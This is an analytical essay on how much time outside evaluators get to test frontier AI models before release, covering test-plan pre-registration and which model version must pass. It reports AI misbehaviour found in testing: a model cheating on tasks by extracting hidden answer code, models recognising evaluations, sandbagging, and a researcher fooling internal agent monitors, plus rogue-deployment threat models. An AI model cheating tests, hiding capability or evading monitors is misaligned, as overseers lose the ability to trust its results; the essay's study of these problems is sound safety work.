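In its published timeline, METR describes its evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max as taking two weeks, but it had at most three working days to collect the final results for its draft report. METR received an early checkpoint on 4 November and another on 7 November. OpenAI answered METR's most important questions about the model's training and use on 10 November, and confirmed on 11 November that the newer checkpoint was the final one. On 12 November, OpenAI warned that a bug might have affected the results and said that METR should ideally rerun the tests. The results in the report date from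 after that warning, except where it refers to an early checkpoint, and METR sent OpenAI the draft on 14 November.

METR still learned a lot. It gave the model up to 32 million tokens per attempt, its largest budget so far, and found that the benefit was modest beyond 5 million. It checked 27 runs that an automated monitor had flagged as possible cheating and concluded that 14 were real. It also read many failed runs by an earlier checkpoint and identified seven faulty tasks. Removing these raised the model's estimated time horizon from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes. (METR's main time horizon uses a 50% success rate, not AISI's 80%.)

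METR could do this quickly because it already had a set of tasks, a scaffold and results from GPT-5 to compare with. Its evaluation is good evidence that a short window can be enough for a modest update to a familiar model. But METR couldn't complete a like-for-like comparison with other scaffolds, and it relied on several assurances from OpenAI that it hadn't independently verified, including that OpenAI had shared every elicitation technique known to improve performance drastically. With a less familiar model or a less cooperative developer, nine weekdays would have produced much weaker evidence.

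### Why Apollo gave no verdict on Claude Opus 4.6

Apollo Research received its first checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on Saturday 24 January 2026 and a second on Monday 26 January. Anthropic released the model on Thursday 5 February. According to miclchen, Apollo indicated that it had less time for testing than those dates suggest. Anthropic reported in its system card that Apollo decided against giving any formal assessment because it expected the necessary experiments to take significant time to develop.

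The difficulty was likely that models had become good at recognizing tests. Charnock and colleagues mention that Apollo had raised this problem about Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose low rates of deception might have reflected its awareness of being tested. *Claude Opus 4.6*, by thezvi, quotes a warning in the system card that Opus 4.6 could often tell an evaluation from real use even when it didn't say so. If a model behaves well only because it recognizes the test, running the same test more often won't help. Someone has to design a more realistic one, and design takes the most time when existing methods have stopped working.

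Apollo's decision to decline was more useful than a weak pass, which readers might have found reassuring, because it made clear that Apollo's work gave no basis for a conclusion. But the release did not depend on Apollo reaching a conclusion, and Anthropic released the model twelve days after Apollo first saw it.

A binding minimum of 20 business days would have given Apollo until late February. Nobody has published an estimate of how long the experiments would have taken, so that might not have been enough either. A stronger rule would require the developer to wait for a conclusion or explain publicly why it could proceed without one. The Code has a partial version of this rule. If a developer can't find a qualified outside evaluator despite starting its search early, it must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. That provision doesn't mention an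 evaluator who agrees to test a model and then runs out of time.

### The case against a fixed minimum

Industry representatives objected to the testing provisions while the EU was drafting the Code. *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act’s second draft*, a comment in the German parliament's lobby register, argued that guaranteed time, computing budgets, engineering support and "non-restrictive" access for outside evaluators went far beyond the industry's developing norms. It also favoured relying more on methods used after release, such as independent research and bug bounties (rewards for people who report flaws).

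The appeal to industry norms is weak, because the norm is what critics of short windows want to change. A better argument for short windows is that testing can continue after release, when it can last for months, involve far more people, and examine the version that customers use. But testing after release comes too late for a danger that appears in the first few weeks, and a developer can't recall a model whose files it has published for anyone to download.

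The comment also warned that detailed rules would lock in current methods and divert safety staff to redundant paperwork. It objected to requirements such as a set percentage of engineering hours and reports every six months. The concern partly applies to evaluation windows too. If better automation would let a team do four weeks' work in two, a fixed four-week minimum gives it little reason to invest in the automation. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, similarly presents outside assessment as something for developers to use "where appropriate", alongside their own tests. But a launch date affects developers' judgment of what is appropriate.

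A longer evaluation also has drawbacks. Charnock and colleagues mention the staff needed to oversee it and the delay to the release. The delays don't add up across models, because a company can train its next model while evaluators test the current one. It can still release as many models a year, each four weeks later than it otherwise would.

METR's time horizons give a rough idea of how far a company would fall behind by waiting. The report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max compares the model with two trends, one in which the time horizon doubles every seven months and one in which it doubles every four. On those trends, if one developer waits four weeks and its rivals don't, their best models can handle tasks about 10% to 17% longer than its own can. That is a modest technical disadvantage, though launching second may hurt the company more than a gap of that size implies. The main commercial argument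 for a common rule is that no developer would fall behind if all of them had to wait, though users would still get useful models later than they otherwise would.

A developer can reduce the burden of a longer evaluation by releasing a model in stages. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) describes a preview limited to a small group of trusted partners. OpenAI started the preview at the US government's request and expected general release to follow within weeks. A preview like this could give outside evaluators several more weeks while some customers already have the model. It would work best against misuse by the general public, since the trusted partners would be exposed to any unreliable behaviour from the start.

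A fixed period could also become a formality. Evaluators might run last year's tests in the first three days, wait out the rest, and report that they had the full 20 days. Or the minimum might become the usual maximum, and a team facing something truly new would struggle to get a fifth week. No developer has followed a strict 20-day rule for long enough to test these predictions.

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows why extra days alone may achieve little. On its usual software tasks, METR detected a higher rate of cheating than for any public model it had evaluated with the same scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimated time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it discarded those attempts, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of these estimates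 robust.

METR needed harder tasks and tasks that were harder to cheat on. Evaluators can build these between launches, so a minimum window works best alongside steady funding for new tests. The window should also come with a condition for finishing, such as METR's rule that debugging continues until no spurious failures are left. Testing would then last at least 20 days, and evaluators who had more to do could continue.

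### Anthropic's missed interval

A rule meant to guarantee testing can itself create a deadline. The first version of Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, set a three-month interval for evaluations. Anthropic (2026) disclosed in an October 2024 entry in the policy's changelog that it had finished its latest round three days late. It said the extra days had let its teams improve their elicitation and produce better evaluations. It then lengthened the interval to six months "to avoid lower-quality, rushed elicitation".

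This is a small case, and the only account of it is Anthropic's own. The entry includes no scores from before and after the extra three days, so outsiders cannot tell how much they helped. Still, Anthropic admitted that it had broken its own rule and that following it would have meant worse tests. It also reported that some of its evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as taking the best of several answers or prompting the model to reason step by step. It judged that there was a low risk that it had substantially underestimated its models.

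Anthropic's rule set a maximum time between rounds of testing, while a minimum window sets the least time a round can take. A short interval between rounds catches rapid improvement, but it puts evaluators under the same pressure as a launch date. Lengthening the interval relieves that pressure but leaves models untested for longer. If time horizons double every four to seven months, they grow by a factor of 1.3 to 1.7 in three months and 1.8 to 2.8 in six. A company could have both protections by testing at least every six months and giving each round at least four weeks.

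### Assessing the company instead of the launch

Launch is also too late to deal with some risks, because a developer's own staff may use a model for weeks or months before the public does. During that time, the model may write code, run experiments and help build its successor. The Code requires a full risk assessment before a model goes on the market. Before then, developers must run "lighter-touch" evaluations at points they choose, such as a stage of development or a change in who can use the model. These don't have to meet the standards of Appendix 3, so the example of 20 business days doesn't apply to them.

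A developer could close this gap by requiring a fixed testing period before its staff start using a new model. No such period appears in Anthropic's log of changes to its policy, which runs to version 3.3 (May 2026), but the log only summarizes the policy. The access levels that Charnock and colleagues propose are for testing before release, so they don't close the gap either.

METR has tried separating the assessment from the launch. Its work on GPT-5 inspired it to extend risk assessment across the industry (METR, 2025), and in early 2026 it ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) gives the assessment window as 16 February to 16 March. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and answered questions about how it used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report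 for each company, agreed with the company on which confidential information could be published, and then wrote a joint public report.

The window was four weeks long, about the same as the Code's example, but METR published the report on 19 May, nine weeks after the window closed. Few companies would delay a launch that long for an outside group to finish its analysis. METR also drew on work that would be hard to fit in before a release. In a separate project, one of its researchers had spent weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that monitors the company's AI agents. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) states that the researcher could disable or fool the monitors with modest effort, but that monitoring of the researcher's own notes would have exposed the attempt almost immediately.

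METR was looking mainly for the risk of a "rogue deployment", in which AI agents run on their own without people's knowledge or permission. It concluded that the companies' internal agents could plausibly have started a small one but couldn't have made it robust against a determined effort to shut it down. Such a conclusion depends on the company's monitoring and security as well as on the model, so it makes sense to assess all three together. In its later report on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR wrote that a traditional evaluation before release can't establish whether models are simply getting better at evading a company's monitors, because doing so requires deep access to internal systems. METR considers periodic assessment "much more promising" than launch-by-launch assessment for risks of this kind.

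Periodic assessment is less suitable for misuse. If a model would help a novice to build a weapon, the danger to the public rises sharply on the day of release, and an assessment three months earlier or later doesn't help much. SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 for biological risks in early April, after the assessment window for METR's pilot had closed and before METR's report came out. Without a separate check at launch, a periodic assessment could have missed that model.

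The companies also kept a lot of control over the pilot. They could not veto the public report, which was an improvement on earlier arrangements, but any of them could have withdrawn silently before approving the use of its confidential information. They could also have information about themselves removed, and METR disclosed a removal only when it considered the omission highly relevant to its conclusions. METR admits that it needed good relations with the companies and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant. Removing the launch date reduces the pressure on evaluators, but they still depend on the companies for access.

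A slower schedule doesn't ensure a sound argument either. In a February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. METR (2026) reviewed that section of the report in May and found that it didn't adequately support its conclusion.

METR now does both kinds of assessment. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists a second periodic exercise, from August to October 2026, and an evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 in partnership with Anthropic, dated 22 September.

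## Would fixing the test plan in advance prevent cuts?

A team with four weeks can still run fewer tests than it planned, and nobody reading the system card will know what the plan was. Scientists deal with a similar problem through pre-registration, in which they write down their hypotheses, methods and analysis before collecting data and file the document in a repository that records the date. *PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, proposes that AI evaluators do the same. It criticizes recent system cards from the largest developers for revealing little about why the company chose the benchmarks it reported, or whether it ran others and left them out.

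### What a plan contains

Take the hypothetical team from earlier, which has to find out before a 30 June launch whether a model can break into a simulated corporate network. If it had written a plan in April, the plan might have looked like this:

| Part of the plan | What the team writes |
|---|---|
| Tests | The new simulated network, for every version of the model that customers will get |
| Elicitation budget | 50 million tokens per attempt, the best available scaffold, and a week of work on prompts using separate practice tasks |
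| Number of attempts | 60 |
| Threshold for each conclusion | One genuine success means "capable". No success in 60 valid attempts means "below the threshold at this budget". Anything else means "inconclusive" |
| Unfinished test | Counts as inconclusive. The company either waits or applies the safeguards it would use for a capable model |
| Deviation log | For each change: the date, the reason, who approved it, its effect on the result, and whether the team had already seen results |

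The number of attempts belongs in the plan because a team can easily reduce it, and doing so can change the result. ChatGPT agent, an OpenAI model that can operate a computer, failed all 16 attempts at one hacking exercise. When OpenAI ran 30 attempts for its GPT-5 system card, the same model succeeded once. If its true success rate was one in thirty, all 16 attempts would fail 58% of the time.

The GPT-5 results also show why the plan should list the model versions to test. The smaller gpt-5-thinking-mini solved that exercise twice, but gpt-5-thinking never did, probably because the larger model tends to stop sooner. A team short of time would naturally test only the larger model.

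Scoring rules also have to be fixed in advance. Time horizon estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol differed widely depending on how cheating was scored. METR already had a standard rule that cheating counts as failure, so readers know it didn't pick the lowest estimate to suit a conclusion. A company without such a rule could look at all the estimates and then decide which one was fair.

The plan can fix in advance how the team will describe a score that is still rising when the token budget runs out. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites an AISI cyber test in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. OpenAI recommends calling such a result a lower bound.

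### A test that breaks five days before launch

The team starts its attempts on 23 June and runs 12 a day. The first day's 12 attempts all fail. Overnight a security certificate in the simulated network expires, which makes the attack impossible to complete. An engineer reading transcripts notices this on 25 June, after 30 failed attempts. Repairs will take two days and the remaining 48 attempts another four, so the test can't finish before 1 July.

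Without a plan, the team has several easy ways to keep the launch date, none of which requires a lie. It can report that the model failed all 30 attempts. Thirty failures would put the upper bound on the success rate at about 10%, but only the first 12 attempts are informative, and 12 failures put the bound at 22%. Or the team can drop the new network and report last year's easier test, and readers of the system card will never learn that a harder one existed.

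Under the plan, the 18 broken attempts don't count, and the result is "inconclusive". The executives can postpone the launch by a few days or release the model with the stronger safeguards. They can also ignore the plan and launch as if the model had passed, but someone then has to approve a log entry stating that the company launched with 12 of 60 attempts done.

The team might also ask to lower the target from 60 attempts to 30. This could be reasonable, and the log would record that the team asked because of the launch date, after seeing 12 failures. A reader could then decide how much to trust the weaker result.

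### Who has tried it

Carro and colleagues divide an evaluation into six phases and have evaluators register the plan after the third, before they collect any data. At the end, evaluators explain every deviation from the plan and file a final report beside it. According to Carro and colleagues, RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) also recommends pre-registration as a gold standard.

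Governments have endorsed parts of this approach. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members include the EU, the UK and the US, tells evaluators to specify what they are evaluating for before they start. It also says they should record any refinements they make to a prompt or scoring rule along the way, why they made them, and how they affected the results. This record is close to a deviation log, although the guidance covers simple automated tests and leaves most questions about AI agents to other documents.

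The AI Security Institute (AISI) is the best example of an evaluator that fixes its test plan in advance, and it does so because of time pressure. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* says that AISI staff write, review and approve their experiments and a draft report of the results before they start setting up the model. The approved document covers the tasks, the human or model baselines, the scoring, the analysis and the headline claims the report might make. It also includes guidelines for elicitation, but not the final prompts and settings, which the team can only work out once it has the model.

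AISI describes fixing the test plan in advance mainly as quality control. Research directors and outside advisers can comment while there is still time to make changes, and the team has less to decide during testing. AISI doesn't mention publishing the plans, so outsiders can't check a finished evaluation against its plan.

Researchers have also pre-registered a large trial of a dangerous capability. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks that model the making of a virus. About half could use AI models as well as the internet. The researchers registered their statistical analysis plan before they learned who was in which group.

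On the planned main measure, 5.2% of the AI group and 6.6% of the internet group completed the core tasks, which is not a significant difference. The AI group did better at growing cells (69% against 55%), but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Among participants who attended nearly every session, the difference was significant (80% against 63%). In an analysis they added later and labelled as such, the researchers estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

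People could quote the main result to reassure the public or the cell-culture result to alarm it, but the registration lets readers see which comparison the researchers had chosen as their main one. The trial also shows why a safety plan needs an "inconclusive" category. So few people finished the core tasks that the main result is compatible with AI more than doubling the chance of success.

This trial wasn't tied to a model's release, and the paper came out months after the models it tested. There is no public record of a developer registering a full plan before testing a frontier model for launch.

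### Thresholds, checklists and reporting standards

Developers publish some of what a test plan would contain. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve companies with published safety frameworks and lists capability thresholds among the elements they share. Fixing a threshold in advance makes it harder for a company to decide after the test that a worrying score is fine, at least until it changes the threshold. But a fixed threshold does not stop the company from cutting back the test that produces the score.

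METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template that developers can copy, shows the gap. A model reaches the template's cyber threshold if it can solve, with 50% reliability, hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. This is unusually precise, but a company could still choose easy eight-hour challenges, or give the model 2 million tokens instead of 50 million. The template names benchmarks only as optional examples. It also suggests when to run lighter tests, such as after every doubling of effective training compute.

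METR's "assurance checklist" addresses a different weakness, an evaluation's reliance on unconfirmed assumptions. When METR evaluated GPT-5, it listed the assumptions behind its conclusions and asked OpenAI to confirm them. OpenAI stated, for example, that it hadn't artificially suppressed relevant abilities, hadn't trained the model to hide its reasoning, and knew of no evidence contradicting METR's main results. METR said the answers made it more confident that the measured capabilities weren't misleading.

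For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR extended the list. OpenAI also stated that it didn't rely on the model for critical safety or evaluation work, and it shared confidential information about METR's forecast of future capabilities.

No test plan could supply this information, because even a perfectly executed test may mislead if the developer trained the model to underperform. But the checklist records what a developer believes about its model and doesn't commit anyone to a set of tests, so a company could answer every question honestly after cutting its testing in half. The two would work well together if the plan required the developer's answers before the evaluators drew a conclusion.

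Reporting standards apply after the tests are over. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) sets out what system cards should disclose about chemical and biological tests. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), which compares recent reports with that standard, argues that wider disclosure would help because developers sometimes test under significant time constraints. OpenAI's playbook asks evaluators to report the budget, the number of attempts, the elicitation methods and how they handled broken tasks. It also asks them to make some choices in advance when they compare models, but it doesn't call for a registered plan.

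Good reporting would expose a small budget or a low number of attempts, but not a test that the team planned and then dropped, because the report covers only what the team did. Carro and colleagues worry that disclosure after the fact can make questionable practices look respectable. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) comes closer to a remedy. Its checklist has an item on whether a publicly verifiable, timestamped plan existed before anyone built the evaluation.

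Even ordinary reporting varies between companies. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced technology, compared what eight AI companies had disclosed about elicitation. It found relevant details for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but none for Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud.

### What registration did for medical trials

One piece of evidence for pre-registration comes from research on heart disease. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin, in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (2015), looked at 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Around 2000, researchers running such trials had to start registering their main outcome in advance. A significant benefit on the main outcome was found in 17 of the 30 trials published before 2000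 (57%), but in only 2 of the 25 published later (8%).

One explanation is that researchers used to measure many things and present the most favourable one as the main result. The later trials offer some support for this, since 12 of the 25 found a significant benefit on a cardiovascular measure other than the registered one. If the researchers had been free to choose the main measure afterwards, about half of the trials could have looked successful.

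But the comparison can't separate the effect of registration from other changes around 2000. Ordinary care for heart patients improved greatly over the period, partly through statins and better control of blood pressure, so new treatments had to beat a higher standard. Kaplan and Irvin found that the share of trials using a placebo had not changed, but this doesn't rule out the effect of better care, because patients who receive a placebo usually get ordinary care as well. Registration probably explains some of the drop, but nobody can tell from these 55 trials how much.

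Researchers can register a plan and still depart from it when few people check. *COMPare* (Goldacre et al., 2019) compared the reported outcomes with those specified in advance for all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks. On average, the trials correctly reported 76% of their planned main outcomes and 55% of their secondary ones, and each added about five new outcomes without declaring them as new. Goldacre's team found discrepancies serious enough for a correction letter in 58 trials (87%), and the journals published 23 of the letters.

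Editors at the *Annals of Internal Medicine*, one of the journals, objected that COMPare relied on early registry entries, which are often vague or out of date, and ignored legitimate later amendments. Some of the 58 trials may therefore have had good reasons for their changes. A public log of amendments would have settled many of these disputes.

A researcher testing a heart drug usually hopes to find an effect, but an AI company with a launch date hopes to find no dangerous capabilities. If pre-registration works for AI evaluations, it should therefore produce more findings of danger and more inconclusive results. Careless capability testing also tends to help the launch, because it can miss a real danger, whereas a careless drug trial tends to disappoint the company by missing a real benefit.

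### Tests that nobody could have planned

A common objection is that a plan written in April won't fit the model that arrives in June. This objection has some merit. A team that followed an old plan exactly when testing Claude Opus 4.6 would have learned little, because the model was too capable for Anthropic's cyber benchmarks and Apollo Research needed new experiments to assess it.

Carro and colleagues reply that a plan still allows exploration and only shows which decisions came first. *PREP-Eval* accepts deviations that evaluators can clearly explain. There is also direct evidence that researchers can plan tests for models that don't exist yet. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) describes a team that tried its method on 14 existing models and registered the full protocol, including rules for which future models would qualify, on 25 March 2026.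 The team then ran the protocol on six models released later. This worked because the team already had its tasks, so it doesn't show that anyone can plan for an ability they don't expect.

Even if a plan can't name every test in advance, it can set a rule for adding tests. AISI's pilot approach began with automated tests that take a few days. If these found something surprising or worrying, AISI moved on to one or two weeks of more manual work and then, if necessary, several weeks with outside experts. A developer could adopt the same rule and reserve part of its evaluation window for follow-up tests.

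Requiring only a clear explanation for a deviation is too lenient for a company in a hurry, because "we ran out of time" is a clear explanation. It would be better to let evaluators add tests freely, as long as they label them, but require approval for cuts from someone who isn't responsible for the launch date. A cut would also automatically weaken the conclusion the team may draw.

Changes that a team makes after seeing results need the most care, even when they are improvements. When METR removed the seven faulty tasks from its evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it kept the original figure as its main estimate, reported the revised figure beside it, and warned that the procedure was highly biased because METR had looked for faults only among failures. It also removed the same tasks from GPT-5's results and found that both models' estimates rose by about 28%, so their relative results stayed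 about the same. Any developer could handle a late change this way.

Carro and colleagues say their protocol is poorly suited to very short timelines, which is where this safeguard is supposed to help. AISI's answer is to write the plan before the model arrives, so planning doesn't use up testing time. A company can also write a thin plan. If managers already know the schedule will be tight, they can promise only ten attempts and then deliver all ten. In medicine, regulators in most countries have to approve a trial's plan before it starts. For AI, a reviewer could at least compare each plan with the one for the previous model and ask why anything had shrunk.

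### Who has to see the plan

Fixing the test plan in advance prevents some cuts, because it moves work out of the rushed final weeks and stops anyone from quietly treating an unfinished test as a pass. Executives who are determined to launch can still cut tests, and those cuts will be visible only to people who have the plan.

If only the evaluation team holds the test plan, the team can rewrite it under pressure without anyone else knowing. Carro and colleagues allow for private registration with a review board or a secure third party. They add that a company could run its tests first and then "register" a plan that matches them, which is much harder if a reviewer may demand changes before testing starts. The plan also has to be dated before the results. *Frontier Lag* follows good practice in registering its protocol and listing deviations, but it specifies only that the timestamp came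 before the manuscript went online.

Publishing the full test plan could help an attacker by revealing the details of dangerous-capability tests. Those details could also end up in the training data of later models, which would then score well from memory. A developer could instead give the complete plan to an outside evaluator or a regulator before testing begins, and publish a version without the sensitive tasks. It could also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the full plan, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the text.

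An outside party that receives a confidential test plan needs at least the right to say publicly that the developer didn't complete it. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under an agreement that gave OpenAI the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR says OpenAI's review didn't change its conclusions, but warns the public not to treat such an evaluation as robust formal oversight.

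The recipient also has to make the comparison before the launch. When medical journals did publish COMPare's letters, the median delay was 99 days. By then an AI company may already have released its next model.

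## Which version of the model must pass before release?

A company can run every planned test and still release a different model from the one it tested. Training often continues after evaluators receive a checkpoint, and product teams add tools and settings after that. Someone then has to decide whether the old results apply to the new version.

### What can change after the tests

Developers first train a model on a huge body of text, then train it further to follow instructions, use tools and refuse harmful requests. This second stage, called post-training, costs much less to repeat than the first, so a company can keep improving the model until shortly before launch. A version that often makes mistakes in its commands may fail a hacking test that a slightly later version passes, even if the training in between added no knowledge of hacking.

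A new tool or more computing power during use can also change a model's abilities, even if its weights, the numbers that training produces, stay the same. If a model solves a hacking task on 5% of attempts, a product that runs eight independent attempts and keeps any that works will solve it 34% of the time.

Late training can also lower a score by teaching the model to refuse. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra scored 63% on 60 questions about practical laboratory knowledge. This was below OpenAI's 80% warning level, but the model had refused many of the questions. When OpenAI counted refusals as correct, it got an upper bound of 90%. Evaluators therefore need both the release version and a "helpful-only" version, which has not been trained to refuse.

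Deadlines push testing onto earlier checkpoints because some tests, such as trials with human participants and work by outside experts, take weeks and can't be hurried. A company with a fixed launch date has to start them before training ends, while the product team wants to use the remaining days to improve the model. OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason before answering, on 5 December 2024 and an improved version on 17 December. A four-week test begun on 5 December would still have been under way when customers got the improved version. At that pace a company can't repeat every test on each new version, so it needs a rule for which tests to repeat.

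### How a release gate works

Suppose that the hypothetical team from earlier doesn't wait for training to finish on 8 June. It tests a checkpoint from 20 May, which succeeds in 30% of its attempts at a set of simulated attacks. The team's plan treats 40% as dangerous. A release gate would then work like this:

1. **Freeze the weights.** Training stops on 8 June and the team locks the result. Product staff can keep training a copy, but the copy counts as a new version.
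2. **Identify the version.** The team computes a cryptographic fingerprint of the weights. It also records the standing instructions, tools, token limits and safety filters, along with any compression of the weights to make the model cheaper to run.
3. **Test it.** After a major change the team runs the full plan. After a minor one it runs a bridging set, a smaller group of tests that it has already run on the earlier checkpoint. The set should concentrate on abilities that were close to a threshold and on those that the latest training could have improved.
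4. **Compare the results.** The team applies a rule that it fixed in advance, and runs the full plan if the bridging set doesn't settle the matter.
5. **Reopen testing if anything changes.** If someone alters the weights or the recorded settings, the approval lapses and the team returns to the first step.

The bridging set has to be large enough to support a conclusion. Suppose the final checkpoint succeeds in 34% of attempts. With 100 independent attempts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 25% to 43%, which includes the danger threshold. With 1,000 attempts, the range would be 31% to 37%, and the model would pass. The gate should require evidence that the final version is below the threshold, because a careless team could make 100 attempts, find no statistically significant difference between 34% and 30%, and report that nothing had changed.

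A bridging set can also fail to test a relevant ability. If the product team has added a web browser since May, repeating tests without a browser won't show what the model can do with one.

It is easy to misidentify which version of a model was tested. In the o1 system card, OpenAI (2024) reported that GPT-4o answered 50% of the questions correctly on PersonQA, a test of facts about people, and made things up 30% of the time. In the system card for its next large model, GPT-4.5, OpenAI (2025) gave GPT-4o's figures as 28% and 52%. The o1 card lists those same figures for a smaller model, GPT-4o mini, so someone probably mixed up the two models. Wrong settings also cause errors. OpenAI misconfigured a medical benchmark when testing Astra and corrected the scores 19 days after release.

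Outside evaluators usually access a model online and can't inspect its weights, so they have to trust the developer about which version they are using. A public fingerprint would let an auditor with access to the company's systems check this later.

### The o1 system card

When OpenAI released o1, readers noticed that it scored below its preview version on some of the published tests. One industry analyst guessed that OpenAI had compressed the model too heavily or shortened its thinking time. An OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" replied that the company had run some of the benchmarks on an earlier checkpoint, which followed instructions less well, and that the released model was better.

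thezvi, in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, objected that OpenAI had published safety results under the name of a model that it hadn't tested. He asked OpenAI on 11 December which results applied to the release and had no substantive answer two days later. On 19 December, two weeks after launch, OpenAI added an explanation to the card. It had run its tests for dangerous capabilities, and its outside red teaming (attempts by experts to make the model misbehave), on a "near-final" checkpoint. The tests of whether the model refuses harmful requests used the version released on 5 December. The card didn't cover the version released on 17 December at all.

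The tests that mattered most for severe risks used an earlier checkpoint of o1, as thezvi thought. He was wrong to think the refusal tests did too, though he could hardly have known. He also guessed that METR had tested the final o1, but METR had received an earlier checkpoint as well.

OpenAI argued that the earlier results still applied because the base model hadn't changed and the later training had only brought incremental improvements in following instructions and formats. That argument is less reassuring for tests of agents than for tests of knowledge. METR had estimated that about 70% of the failures it observed were probably spurious, including failures to use the tools correctly. Better instruction-following could plausibly remove some of these failures.

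According to roon, the dangerous-capability tests were meant to certify that the model wasn't dangerous, not to show off its abilities. A weaker checkpoint is especially unsuitable for that purpose. If it had failed, the stronger release would probably have failed too, but its passing is much less informative about the release.

The mismatch probably didn't change the decision. OpenAI rated o1 "medium" for persuasion and for chemical, biological and nuclear risks, and "low" for cyberattacks and autonomy. Its rules allowed release at "medium" or below. thezvi suspected that some of the "low" ratings should have been "medium", but he would have been surprised by a "high".

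### What outside evaluators received

METR had access to an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5 for a week in February 2025. It ran quick experiments in a scaffold designed for o1 and estimated a time horizon of about 30 minutes. OpenAI also shared some of its own results, which METR found consistent with its measurements.

OpenAI did something close to a bridging test for GPT-4.5. It ran automated dangerous-capability tests throughout training and on early post-trained checkpoints, then made a final automated sweep of the launched model. The stakes were low, because GPT-4.5 did worse than o1 on most of these tests. Even with 12 attempts at each task, it solved only 2% of the professional-level hacking challenges, so a little more post-training was unlikely to make it a serious threat.

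OpenAI had divided the work similarly for o3-mini, a smaller reasoning model. OpenAI's *o3-mini System Card* reports that red teaming and two persuasion tests with human participants used a near-final checkpoint, while all other evaluations used the launched model. This was a clear improvement on o1, because OpenAI ran the slow tests that need people first and repeated whatever it could automate. It still had to judge whether the human results remained valid, and it again argued that they did because the base model was unchanged and the later improvements were small.

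Anthropic gave AISI an "early snapshot" of Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to the system card passages that miclchen quotes. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* lists AISI's work under the alignment assessment, which examines how a model tends to behave. An early snapshot may be a worse guide to the released model's behaviour than to its ability, because much post-training is meant to change behaviour.

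In June 2026, OpenAI gave METR the final checkpoint of GPT-5.6 Sol, a "railfree" version (OpenAI's name for a model without the usual refusals), and access to the model's raw reasoning. This is close to what a good release gate would give an outside evaluator. Even with the right version, METR couldn't make a robust estimate of the model's time horizon because the model cheated.

Nor has final-checkpoint access become standard practice at OpenAI. For GPT-6 Astra, three months later, SecureBio tested pre-release checkpoints, one of them helpful-only.

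Early access has its own advantages. The section on METR's work in OpenAI's GPT-4.5 card says that testing only a fully trained model supports limited assurances. Testing during development can help reveal sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly, and can expose a faulty test while there is time to replace it. In one of OpenAI's biology tests, interim checkpoints of Astra worked out from the name of a software setting that each question had only one right answer. OpenAI decided to retire the test partly for this reason. Ideally, evaluators would prepare on an early checkpoint and base their conclusions on the final one.

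### Are near-final versions almost identical?

OpenAI argues that two checkpoints with the same base model and slightly different post-training will have nearly the same dangerous capabilities. Some of the Astra results support this. OpenAI ran three biology tests on both the ordinary model and a helpful-only version, and the table compares the results.

| Biology test | Ordinary version | Helpful-only version | Danger threshold |
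|---|---|---|---|
| Effects of changes to a human protein | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| Entry of bat coronaviruses into cells | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Evolution of viruses that infect bacteria (lower is better) | 13.13 | 12.58 | 9.40 |

The differences are small, they don't consistently favour either version, and every score is far from the threshold. OpenAI's summary used whichever result was closer to the danger level, which is a sensible rule for any company with results from two versions. This is only indirect support, though, because a helpful-only model isn't the same as a near-final checkpoint.

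AISI's results with Mythos Preview suggest the opposite, since only the newer of the two checkpoints completed both simulated networks. However, those checkpoints may have been further apart in training than the two versions of o1.

Behaviour may vary more. OpenAI updates GPT-4o under the same name, and its system cards compare new models with recent versions of it. The cards for o1 and GPT-4.5, published less than three months apart, include these results:

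| Model and test | December 2024 | February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o: avoids unsafe answers (hard set) | 71% | 83% |
| GPT-4o: answers harmless requests (standard set) | 91% | 71% |
| o1: avoids unsafe answers (hard set) | 92% | 92% |
| o1: answers harmless requests (standard set) | 93% | 79% |

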